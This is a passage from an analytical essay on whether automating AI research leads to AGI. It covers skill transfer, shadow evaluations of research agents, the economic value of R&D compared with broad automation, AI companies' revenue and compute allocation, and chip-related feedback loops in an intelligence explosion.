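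Reed argues that Cotra's premise would not help with this, because a model that needs a thousandth of the data still can't learn from none. He also doesn't think companies could simulate the missing experience, because AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether practice in a simulation had improved the real skill. In a market, some of the information does not exist yet, because nobody knows what customers will prefer until they choose, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He is equally sceptical that the researchers could design a method for learning any job on arrival, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it.

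His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated company could keep raising its test scores and mistake this for general progress. Reed reports that on SWE-Bench, a standard coding test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled has the same weakness because it refers to benchmark scores, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

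A good reply is that AI companies are not closed off, and they have good reason to open up further when they need data. Lee raised a similar problem with Cotra, which is that chip factories depend on the unwritten knowledge of thousands of workers in Taiwan. She answered that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. Alternatively, AI might learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Reed concedes in his footnotes that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, although he expects this to be slow and expensive.

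The disagreement is then about how much contact with the world AI needs. The fault in the chip factory occurs 50 times a year, even if nobody has ever recorded it. A slow learner would have to watch for a thousand years, and a fast one for a single year. Better learning methods can greatly reduce how much experience AI needs, though they can't replace it. Reed argues convincingly that AGI needs deployment, but much less convincingly that the deployment has to be long. His argument is strongest for work in which each result takes a long time to arrive, such as building a company, because even a perfect learner has to wait for the outcome.

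Some evidence also suggests that companies can build AIs that are better at learning without knowing what those AIs will have to learn. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. These environments respond immediately and contain no customers or competitors, so a high score falls far short of showing that AI can run a business. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only becomes good at things it has practised.

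If Reed is right, the company that wins the race to automate AI research could still lose the race to AGI to a rival that has weaker research but more customers, and permission to learn from their data.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Practice on checkable tasks might still improve AI at work that no computer can check, which would greatly weaken Reed's objection. AI has gone beyond the problems it trained on by proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. But a computer can check a new proof as easily as an old one, so AI has moved from known to unknown answers within the same kind of task.

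Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think most tests measure only the verifiable part of that research. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) similarly distinguishes clean from messy work, and he calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

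Some of the evidence for the gap comes from a test that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to design. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions of two AI papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

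The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished early, with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

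Reed's theory fits rather badly with how the agents handled feedback. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and spotted many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had useful feedback on the quality of their work without any contact with the outside world, but failed to act on it. This looks like a weakness that companies could at least partly train away.

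Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They had also worked on the question for months, although the agents left hours unused, so a longer deadline probably would not have helped them much. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and the agent failed in nearly all the same ways. Companies have released stronger models since.

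The result is evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require running the same test on several generations of models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly. Models also failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which suggests the gap is real.

Even a lasting gap would leave room for a lot of progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary, says that agents can speed up narrow work such as making AI systems more efficient, but that this is unlikely to lead to explosive progress. This may underrate efficiency. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was usually the weaker of the two conditions for an intelligence explosion, and computers can measure improvements in it. Agents that are poor at open-ended research could therefore still strengthen the loop where it is weakest, though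 they would need another way to reach the remaining capabilities.

### The limits of current methods

One can accept that AI will automate AI research and still doubt that this research leads to AGI. Much of AI companies' current work consists of recombining known techniques, building practice environments, doing moderately deep mathematics and keeping whatever raises the score. Because the score can be checked, AI may well learn to do all this at enormous speed. But if today's methods can't produce AGI, automation will only bring the companies to the limits of those methods sooner. Automating the improvement of piston engines in 1930 would soon have produced superb piston engines, but not necessarily a jet engine. Khosravirad's belief that AGI still requires several fundamental breakthroughs supports this doubt.

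Two recent tests measure how well AI can find better methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of one of them, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's technique has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the improvement the human researchers had found.

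*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes the other test, which is broader and has 45 tasks collected from about 60 AI researchers. Each agent starts with a working solution, and its score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes on a hidden test. If the starting solution solves 11% of the problems and the agent's solves 74%, for example, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71% of the gap. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On tasks about pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because a perfect result on some tasks means making no prediction errors, which is impossible with ordinary text, so a human researcher might also score low on them.

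These results weaken both the usual argument and the critics' objection to it. The usual argument depends on AI that can invent methods, which AI is not yet good at. But the technique in Epoch's test is a refinement of current methods. If AI can't yet find even refinements, companies may be further from automating today's kind of research than critics assume, and nobody has come near the limits critics predict.

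Defenders of the usual argument can also reply that reaching the limit of current methods would put researchers in an excellent position to find new ones. Once AI did the routine research, people could spend all their time on unfamiliar ideas and have each one tested within days. AI could therefore help find AGI before it was AGI itself. If the missing breakthrough were a single idea, progress could stall for a while and then speed up suddenly.

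This reply is weakest on judgment. Companies can reward AI for a better score this week, but the value of a new approach may not become clear for years. A million copies of an agent that abandons its ambitious ideas within ten hours would not explore very much. People could choose which ideas to pursue, but then the speed of human judgment would limit the search. In that case, the company with the most automated laboratory might plateau along with its rivals, and a smaller competitor with one good new idea could pass them all.

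### Slow change in AI research, sudden change elsewhere

Daniel Paleka expects AI research to be automated first and other work to follow abruptly. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), he argues that every company serious about winning is trying to automate one job, that of the AI researcher. Until further effort there stops producing gains, such a company has little reason to automate anything else, except to earn money or attract capital.

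Under this constant pressure, companies take the easy gains in AI research as soon as they appear, so its automation should proceed fairly steadily. Other jobs get much less attention, so possible improvements pile up. Once AI research is automated, companies can turn to those jobs and automate them quickly. Paleka expects a year or two in which publicly available models perform far below their potential at work unrelated to AI research. The change would then be more abrupt for a teacher or a novelist than for an AI researcher.

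Paleka agrees with Reed that companies now have to train most skills deliberately. From 2019 to 2023, models that learned from more of the internet got better at almost everything, including things nobody had aimed for. Since then, improvements have come mainly from carefully chosen data and practice environments. Paleka thinks reinforcement learning will generalise somewhat further, but he doubts that broad, unplanned gains will return, because the remaining skills have less in common. He and Reed disagree about what happens when a company does aim at a new job. Paleka thinks models lack the skills because the companies haven't tried very hard to train them. Reed thinks the companies lack the data, so trying harder would bring slow and expensive progress.

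Events since 2025 only partly support Paleka's view. OpenAI's work on open mathematical problems and Anthropic's drug discovery programme suggest that AI research isn't all that matters to these companies. His exception for earning money and attracting capital could cover such projects, but an exception that broad would also mean fewer jobs are neglected. Anthropic found that AI does best at the research tasks most suited to reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle whether Paleka or Reed is right, because companies would put most effort into skills that are easy to train either way.

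Some jobs may also be neglected because they are hard to automate. Accountants leave detailed digital records, and a company can often check whether their sums were right, so a sudden change in their work is easy to imagine. A sudden change is harder to imagine for teachers, even though Paleka uses them as an example, because a school may need a year or more to find out whether a new way of teaching worked. His theory probably fits desk work best.

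If Paleka is right, slow progress in other occupations is not a sign that AGI is far away. The company leading in AI research could look ordinary to people outside the industry until it turned its researchers to something else. Paleka also warns against judging a company by what its AI can do alone. Agents that write code, watch experiments and find bugs can greatly speed up a laboratory even if they would fail a shadow evaluation.

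### Observations that would tell these views apart

The most direct evidence on whether skills transfer is how well a model does at tasks it wasn't trained for. A company could leave a job out of training, such as managing a small shop, and test each new model on it. If the models got better at the job as they got better at AI research, the usual argument would look much stronger. If they improved only after someone built practice environments for shopkeeping, Reed and Paleka would be right that skills have to be trained one at a time.

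The effort that training takes would help to decide between Paleka and Reed. Suppose a well-funded team spent three months adapting an existing model to a neglected job. If the model improved a lot with little effort, that would suggest the ability had been within reach all along, as Paleka expects. If the team instead spent most of its time persuading employers to share data, and the model kept failing in ways the tests hadn't predicted, Reed's account would fit better. If each new model needed far fewer real attempts than the last to learn an unfamiliar job, that would favour Cotra's view over both.

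New shadow evaluations should show whether the gap in open-ended research is closing. If, by the end of 2027, agents wrote papers that the original authors would accept, the failures of 2026 would look like an ordinary stage in development. If the objection about current methods is right, agents will match people at refining existing techniques, but researchers will still come up with every new approach that matters. More convincing evidence against the objection would be rival companies adopting a method proposed by AI for their largest training runs, because they would have little reason to use it unless it worked.

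Cotra would push back her forecast if general-purpose robots stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would start to think he was wrong if companies began producing humanoid robots in rapidly growing numbers, even mediocre ones. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra also asks for a detailed map of AI production that shows how many people it still needs, so that researchers could track the number. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. For her forecast to come true, AI production would have to be able to run without any of them by about 2036.

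## Where the economic value lies

A company could win the race to automate AI research and find that most of the money was in other uses of AI. The heads of AI companies tend to expect AI's greatest benefits to come from research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has written that AI's effect on scientific progress is likely to "surpass everything else". Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that AI able to do all research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if people used it for nothing else. But they think the same AI would create more value by doing ordinary work, and that AI companies will earn most of their revenue from that work.

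### Research's share of past growth

Erdil and Barnett start with US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this growth came from capital deepening, or more equipment per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that remains after economists account for extra labour and capital. New technology raises TFP, but so do better management, practice on the job and the spread of good methods between firms.

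The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits R&D financed by private firms with about 0.2 of the 0.8 percentage points of TFP growth. Public money pays for about a quarter of American R&D, and Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated in 2023 that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public R&D contribute 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth.

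Erdil and Barnett then compare elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. The elasticity is about 0.6 for labour, and they put it at roughly a fifth of that, or 0.12, for R&D. On these numbers, doubling labour would raise output by 52%, compared with 9% for doubling R&D. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so automating 5% of all work would replace about as much in wages as automating all research.

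The result depends heavily on how much TFP growth comes from research. An influential paper by Bloom and colleagues (2020) attributes all of it to research, which implies that the elasticity of output with respect to R&D is about 0.3. Doubling R&D would then raise output by 23%. Erdil and Barnett call the attribution unsupported, and point out that even 0.3 is only half the elasticity for labour.

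The treatment of capital matters just as much. Growth accounting credits the output from a new machine to investment, even if the firm bought the machine only because research had made it worth having. In the standard model of economic growth, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7% (1% divided by labour's elasticity of 0.6), because the extra output funds more capital.

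| What counts as research's contribution | Percentage points of growth a year | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Private R&D | 0.2 | 11% |
| Private and public R&D | 0.4 | 21% |
| Private and public R&D, with the investment it induces | 0.67 | 35% |
| All TFP growth | 0.8 | 42% |
| All TFP growth, with the investment it induces | 1.33 | 70% |

One fifth is probably too low as an estimate of how much growth would have disappeared without research, because firms that kept buying more of the same machines would eventually have gained very little from the additional ones.

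The same numbers are also a reason to use AI labour for research while it is scarce. If research has a fifth of labour's effect on output but receives a twentieth of the wages, a dollar spent on research labour raises output about four times as much as a dollar spent on labour in general. Some of that effect comes from laboratories and equipment, so four is too high, but the first AI workers might still be most useful to society as researchers. Growth figures also leave out some of the benefits of research. For example, a cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to national output.

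### Why firms keep so little of the benefit

The research most useful to society may not be the most profitable for a company, because a firm that pays for a discovery usually keeps only part of the benefit. Rivals study the product and design around the patent, the patent expires, and competition forces the firm to pass much of the saving on to customers. Suppose a battery maker could spend $1 billion on research that would save the world $10 billion. If it expected to keep only $500 million of that, it would not do the research.

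Erdil and Barnett say that most of the benefit of R&D escapes in this way, but they give no figure. AI that does ordinary office work avoids this problem because the customer gets the benefit at once and pays for it. They therefore expect AI companies to make more money from agents that can browse the web and use commercial software than from a "Nobel Laureate"-level assistant for biologists.

They also note that the United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private R&D, close to the ratio of what each contributes to growth. But firms invest according to the returns they can keep, so this comparison is weak evidence of what research is worth to everyone else.

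AI research is a partial exception. An AI company can keep a better training method to itself for a while, use it to train a model, and sell that model to every industry. Until rivals catch up, the company collects much more of the benefit than a battery maker would.

### Whether AI will replace researchers first

The last step of the argument is that AI that can do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. The other eight involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. They then had GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it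 will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

This is convincing for biology, but much less so for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett's argument relies on the shortage of compute for experiments. They have no good estimate of how well researchers can substitute for experiments, so they use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which is 0.7. At that value, the acceleration would end before software had become ten times as efficient. Manufacturing is a rather distant comparison, and the direct estimates for AI research vary widely.

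There are also good reasons to expect companies to automate AI research early. Exceptional ability matters more in research than in most jobs, because a single idea can be worth more than years of competent work. Failed attempts usually do little harm, so AI that had nine bad ideas for every excellent one would be useful in research, though not in surgery. Few rules require a person to do the work. AI companies understand this job better than any other, and have years of their own code and experiments to train on. They also pay their researchers so much that AI could be worth using even if it was expensive to run.

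Events so far fit this order better than Erdil and Barnett's. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and large effects on national output and employment have yet to appear, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research. The two measures are not directly comparable, but AI clearly does more of the work inside the leading AI companies than in the economy as a whole.

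That is weak evidence of where most of the value will arise. Suppose the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year. Replacing them all would save $5 billion a year, which is small for this industry. The larger gain would come later, if faster research produced AI that could run a call centre or keep a factory's accounts. An economist would credit most of that gain to automated labour and the AI company would credit its research, and both would be right. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about value even if AI research is automated first.

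The order of automation still matters, because it determines how much warning people get. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of job losses, and changes in public opinion, before AI transforms science or medicine. If companies automate AI research first, the change is more likely to come suddenly, as Paleka expects. Governments may also care more about a few strategic fields, such as chip design and cyberdefence, than about total growth, because automating research in those fields could add more to national power than automating office work.

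### How customers pay for research

The races also depend on one another for money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. They consider it self-evident that this loop is already operating at the level of a single company.

By Todd's count, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its products for programmers and office workers. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view of where the revenue is, although programming is also most of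 what AI research needed from AI at first.

Anthropic's revenue quickly grew to cover the cost of its research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company had $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $2.7 billion on compute for customers and $4.1 billion on compute for training. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Compute for those six months cost $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

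| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute for customers | Revenue left after serving customers | Other compute, mostly for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Under $3 billion | Over $13 billion | About $6 billion |

In 2025, sales covered less than half the cost of research compute. By 2026 they were about twice that cost, though the remainder also had to cover staff and other expenses. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Parekh. OpenAI was further from profit in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

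A company can run on investors' money for a time. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly seven times its revenue, and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Suppose it had then given up its customers and spent the money only on research compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on all compute in the third quarter, and its compute spending grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If two-thirds of that spending is for research, the money would last about five years if spending stayed constant, but less than a year and a half if it kept growing at the current rate. Salaries would shorten both periods.

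Investors might provide more, but they do so because they expect revenue later. Anthropic has also signed contracts for far more compute than it can afford today. Tully counts $630 billion across seven agreements, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. So it seems that no company can run the AI-research race alone for long unless a parent company or government is willing to pay.

Revenue also depends on keeping up in AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as automating its own research, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to rivals. Its revenue growth slowed from over 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker than competitors'.

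Revenue could also make up for a weak software feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Even if Anthropic staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, the recent gain would be only about 9% per point, or about 60% of what the loop needs. In their model, feedback through revenue adds to the software loop and could supply the other 40%, but nobody has measured its strength. Revenue feedback is also slower, because the company has to find customers, collect the money and wait for chips.

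The revenue loop would be weakest if AI got much better at AI research without getting better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this scenario a narrow acceleration. A company's software would become more efficient, but customers would have little reason to pay more for models that still could not do their work. How far skills carry over from AI research to other jobs therefore affects both whether a company can afford to continue and whether it reaches AGI.

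### Dividing scarce compute

A company short of chips cannot serve every customer and run every experiment. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. AI agents have since added to that demand. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months (cited in Cunningham et al.).

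Anthropic's third-quarter figures give a rough idea of the trade-off between using compute to serve customers and using it for research. The company had $16.8 billion in revenue and used about $3.3 billion of compute for customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in about $5. Moving $1 billion of it to research would have cost about $5 billion in sales and raised research compute by 15%. At best, that would have put the company two weeks (15% of a quarter) further ahead. Revenue was growing by $5.2 billion a quarter, so being two weeks ahead would be worth about $0.8 billion a quarter. The company would need more than a year and a half to recover the lost sales, even if research caused all of its growth and no rival copied the improvement.

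But a company would cut free users and heavily discounted work before its average customer. If that compute earned only $1 for each dollar it cost, the company would lose $1 billion in sales and recover it in about four months. A sensible firm therefore moves compute to research until the next customer it would turn away is worth more than the progress it would gain. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research, which suggests that its managers value research highly at the margin, though they may not be able to move some of the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that an AI company may have no operational control over chips that cloud partners run for it.

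An AI company should put serving customers ahead of research when it can buy more chips, because each dollar of compute that serves customers can pay for several dollars of research compute within months. If suppliers have sold out for the next two years, extra revenue can't buy more chips in time, and the company does better to use the chips it has for research. It should also give research more compute when a rival's model is slightly better and customers can switch easily, since a small improvement may then protect a large part of its revenue.

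The calculation would change most if AI research began to sustain its own acceleration. Two weeks gained now could become months later, so the company might reasonably limit customers' access or keep its best model for itself. This would be a large risk, because the company would still have to pay for its compute if the acceleration stopped.

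## Why scarcity moves from thinking to physical infrastructure

Khosravirad's claim that advantage will pass to the owners of chips, power and test facilities relies on a standard idea in economics. If production needs two inputs and one becomes plentiful, the other limits output, and its owners can charge more for it. The size of this effect depends on how easily the plentiful input can replace the scarce one.

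### A worked example

Suppose a battery company's output, *Y*, depends on its physical capacity, *K* (factories, test equipment and power), and on cognitive work, *L* (research, engineering and planning):

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

If the company starts with one unit of each, output is 1. Now AI makes thinking so cheap that the company can use ten times as much. The term 0.5/*L* falls to 0.05, and output rises to 1/0.55, or 1.82. A hundred times as much thinking would raise output to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however much thinking the company uses, because 0.5/*K* stays at 0.5. But with ten times as much thinking and twice the physical capacity, output reaches 3.33.

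The division of income changes even more. Economists usually assume that in a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. Physical capacity and thinking each earn half of the income at first, but after the tenfold increase in thinking, physical capacity earns 91%. A unit of capacity then costs 3.3 times as much as before. A unit of thinking costs 97% less, so the company pays about a third as much in total for ten times as much thinking.

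This result requires competition among AI sellers. If nine of the ten units of thinking come from AI, competing sellers would earn about 0.15 for them. A single seller could charge up to 0.82, the whole increase in output. Cheap thinking therefore moves income to factory owners only if several companies sell AI of similar quality, which is why Khosravirad's claim depends on AGI becoming a commodity.

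### When thinking can replace equipment

The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so thinking is a fairly poor replacement for equipment. The table shows the effect of the same tenfold increase in thinking at other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the thinking | Share of income earned by physical capacity | Output if physical capacity also doubles |
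|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 50% | 4.47 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 24% | 5.24 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 9% | 6 |

At an elasticity of 1, the shares of income stay the same and output can grow without limit. Above 1, the suppliers of thinking take most of the income. Owners of equipment still gain, and at an elasticity of 2 they earn about twice as much as before, because there is much more thinking available for each machine. So the owners of infrastructure would probably get richer in any case, but they would gain more than the AI companies only if the elasticity was below 1.

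Thinking can also make existing equipment more productive. If AI found a way to double the output of every production line, that would have the same effect as doubling *K*, and output would reach 3.33 without a new factory. The ceiling in the example therefore holds only for a given quality of equipment.

AI provides the clearest evidence that thinking can replace equipment. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) cites a study which found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year since 2012. A company that only wanted to match last year's performance could therefore have used a third as many chips. But the leading companies wanted better models, so they used the compute they saved to train those and bought more chips as well.

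The same pattern may explain why Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), got two opposite answers about whether compute can replace researchers. They infer the elasticity from how companies' spending responds to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so a fall in the share of spending that goes to wages suggests that companies are replacing researchers with compute. But frontier experiments also grew, so the price of one experiment could rise even while compute got cheaper. If companies spend a larger share on something that has become more expensive, they probably can't easily replace it. Measuring the input as frontier experiments instead of compute therefore reverses the conclusion, as it did in every variation they tried.

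Both answers could be right, because thinking seems to replace equipment well for matching results that others have already achieved, but poorly for going beyond them. If so, a company that is behind could catch up through cleverness, while the leader would need more chips to stay ahead.

There is less evidence for the economy as a whole. *Hardware and software*, a growth model published by Brookings, sorts all inputs into "brawn" (physical labour, machines and compute) and "brains" (human thought and software). In the model, machines can replace physical labour and software can replace human thought, but production always needs both brawn and brains. US data from 1968 to 2019 support the substitution within each group, with machines providing a growing share of the brawn and software a growing share of the brains. The need for both groups is an assumption, though a plausible one, since every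 product requires some physical action.

However, the scarce input could be human labour rather than physical capital. Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks people still do limit growth, because human labour improves slowly. If AI and robots did 95% of the work on a new power plant and electricians did the rest, a shortage of electricians could hold up construction, and much of the gain would go to the electricians. Owning chips and factories would then be worth less than Khosravirad expects.

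### Three feedback loops

AI could help expand physical capacity, which the example treats as fixed. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add two feedback loops to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their finest features. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the rest of the work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

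| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research and design for chips and chipmaking equipment | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many months to make the chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
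| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The room for growth refers to effective compute, in which making software ten times as efficient counts the same as having ten times as many chips. The odds apply to each loop on its own after full automation, and they don't account for regulation or conflict.

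The 50% for software comes from the same kind of evidence as the estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the objection that teams may not be able to divide up research easily, in which case 50% may be too high. For example, a thousand copies of an AI researcher can't carry out the successive steps of one experiment at the same time.

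For chip technology, Forethought starts from the industry's history, in which each doubling of research effort has led to about five doublings in the computation that a dollar buys. AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less, because that effort also included laboratories and equipment, and because progress will get harder as chips approach physical limits. Even if it achieved a lot less, it could still accelerate progress.

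The argument about chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so returns diminish only if materials or energy run short. Any improvement in the robots themselves would then make growth accelerate.

The estimates of room for growth are much more speculative. For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate 12 orders of magnitude. Five come from their assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train, 100,000 times as many as a person's brain performs while growing up. The other seven are a guess at how far software could surpass the brain. If training that AI took only 10²⁶ operations, about as many as the largest training runs of early 2025, the total would fall to nine orders of magnitude.

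Chips could improve about a hundredfold with present technology, and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold if solar panels in space captured all the energy the sun emits. If past trends continued, software would provide about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip technology would provide two more, and increased production on Earth would provide about another two.

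The slowest loop is therefore the one most likely to accelerate. If the software loop is strong, whoever has the best algorithms and the most chips could get far ahead before anyone builds a new factory. If it is weak, progress depends on chipmakers, equipment suppliers, mines and power companies, and more organizations share control.

Forethought describes three ways this could unfold. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology accelerates much, and growth begins at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace while industry expands. In the bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows, and further progress is limited by hardware. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays enough that there is no noticeable pause.

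Khosravirad's claim fits the gradual and bumpy scenarios. In the rapid scenario, the winner of the AI-research race would still need infrastructure, but its AI would be extremely good at helping suppliers produce more.

### AI in chip design

Chan and colleagues note that designers have long used powerful chips to run the software with which they design better ones, so a weak version of the chip technology loop already exists. In a stronger version, AI would do more of the thinking.

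AI could speed up some parts of this work long before others. A factory can often start making a new chip design right away, but an improvement to one of ASML's machines helps only after ASML has built the new machine and a chipmaker has installed it. Even a finished design takes time to become a usable chip. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and join it to its memory about eight weeks before.

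Chip research is also harder to automate than AI research. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, and engineers outside AI companies pass it on to their apprentices. The tasks vary more, and testing new hardware requires physical experiments. An AI company would need chipmakers' cooperation to collect training data, which gives the chipmakers bargaining power.

Some of the easier gains in chip performance are also gone. Halving the precision of a chip's arithmetic roughly doubles its speed, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give about an eightfold gain and leave little or no room for more. But better designs and denser transistors have also contributed a lot. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 for about 5.5 times the price, according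 to Epoch AI.

### Automating software and hardware research together

Two feedback loops can accelerate progress together even if neither could alone. Suppose each doubling of AI labour leads to 0.7 doublings in software efficiency and 0.6 doublings in chip performance. Each loop would fade by itself. But better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers a company can run, so together they produce 1.3 doublings of AI labour, and progress accelerates. This assumes that the company has AI working on both problems and can replace its chips quickly. In practice it would have to buy new chips, so the gains from better designs would arrive only as fast as factories could make them.

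Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% once chip production is included. If the three feedback loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration would be about 97%. The lower estimate of 90% makes sense if one problem, such as a shortage of useful experiments, could weaken several loops at once.

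*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedbacks together are stronger than diminishing returns.

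In this model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and automating 8% would double growth. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else lead to infinite growth within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely, but the result shows how strongly the loops can reinforce one another.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. (Their original paper put the ratio at about five.) The effect is larger because diminishing returns have historically been much milder in hardware than elsewhere. A company that automates only its own software research may therefore be neglecting the work that would do most to keep progress accelerating.

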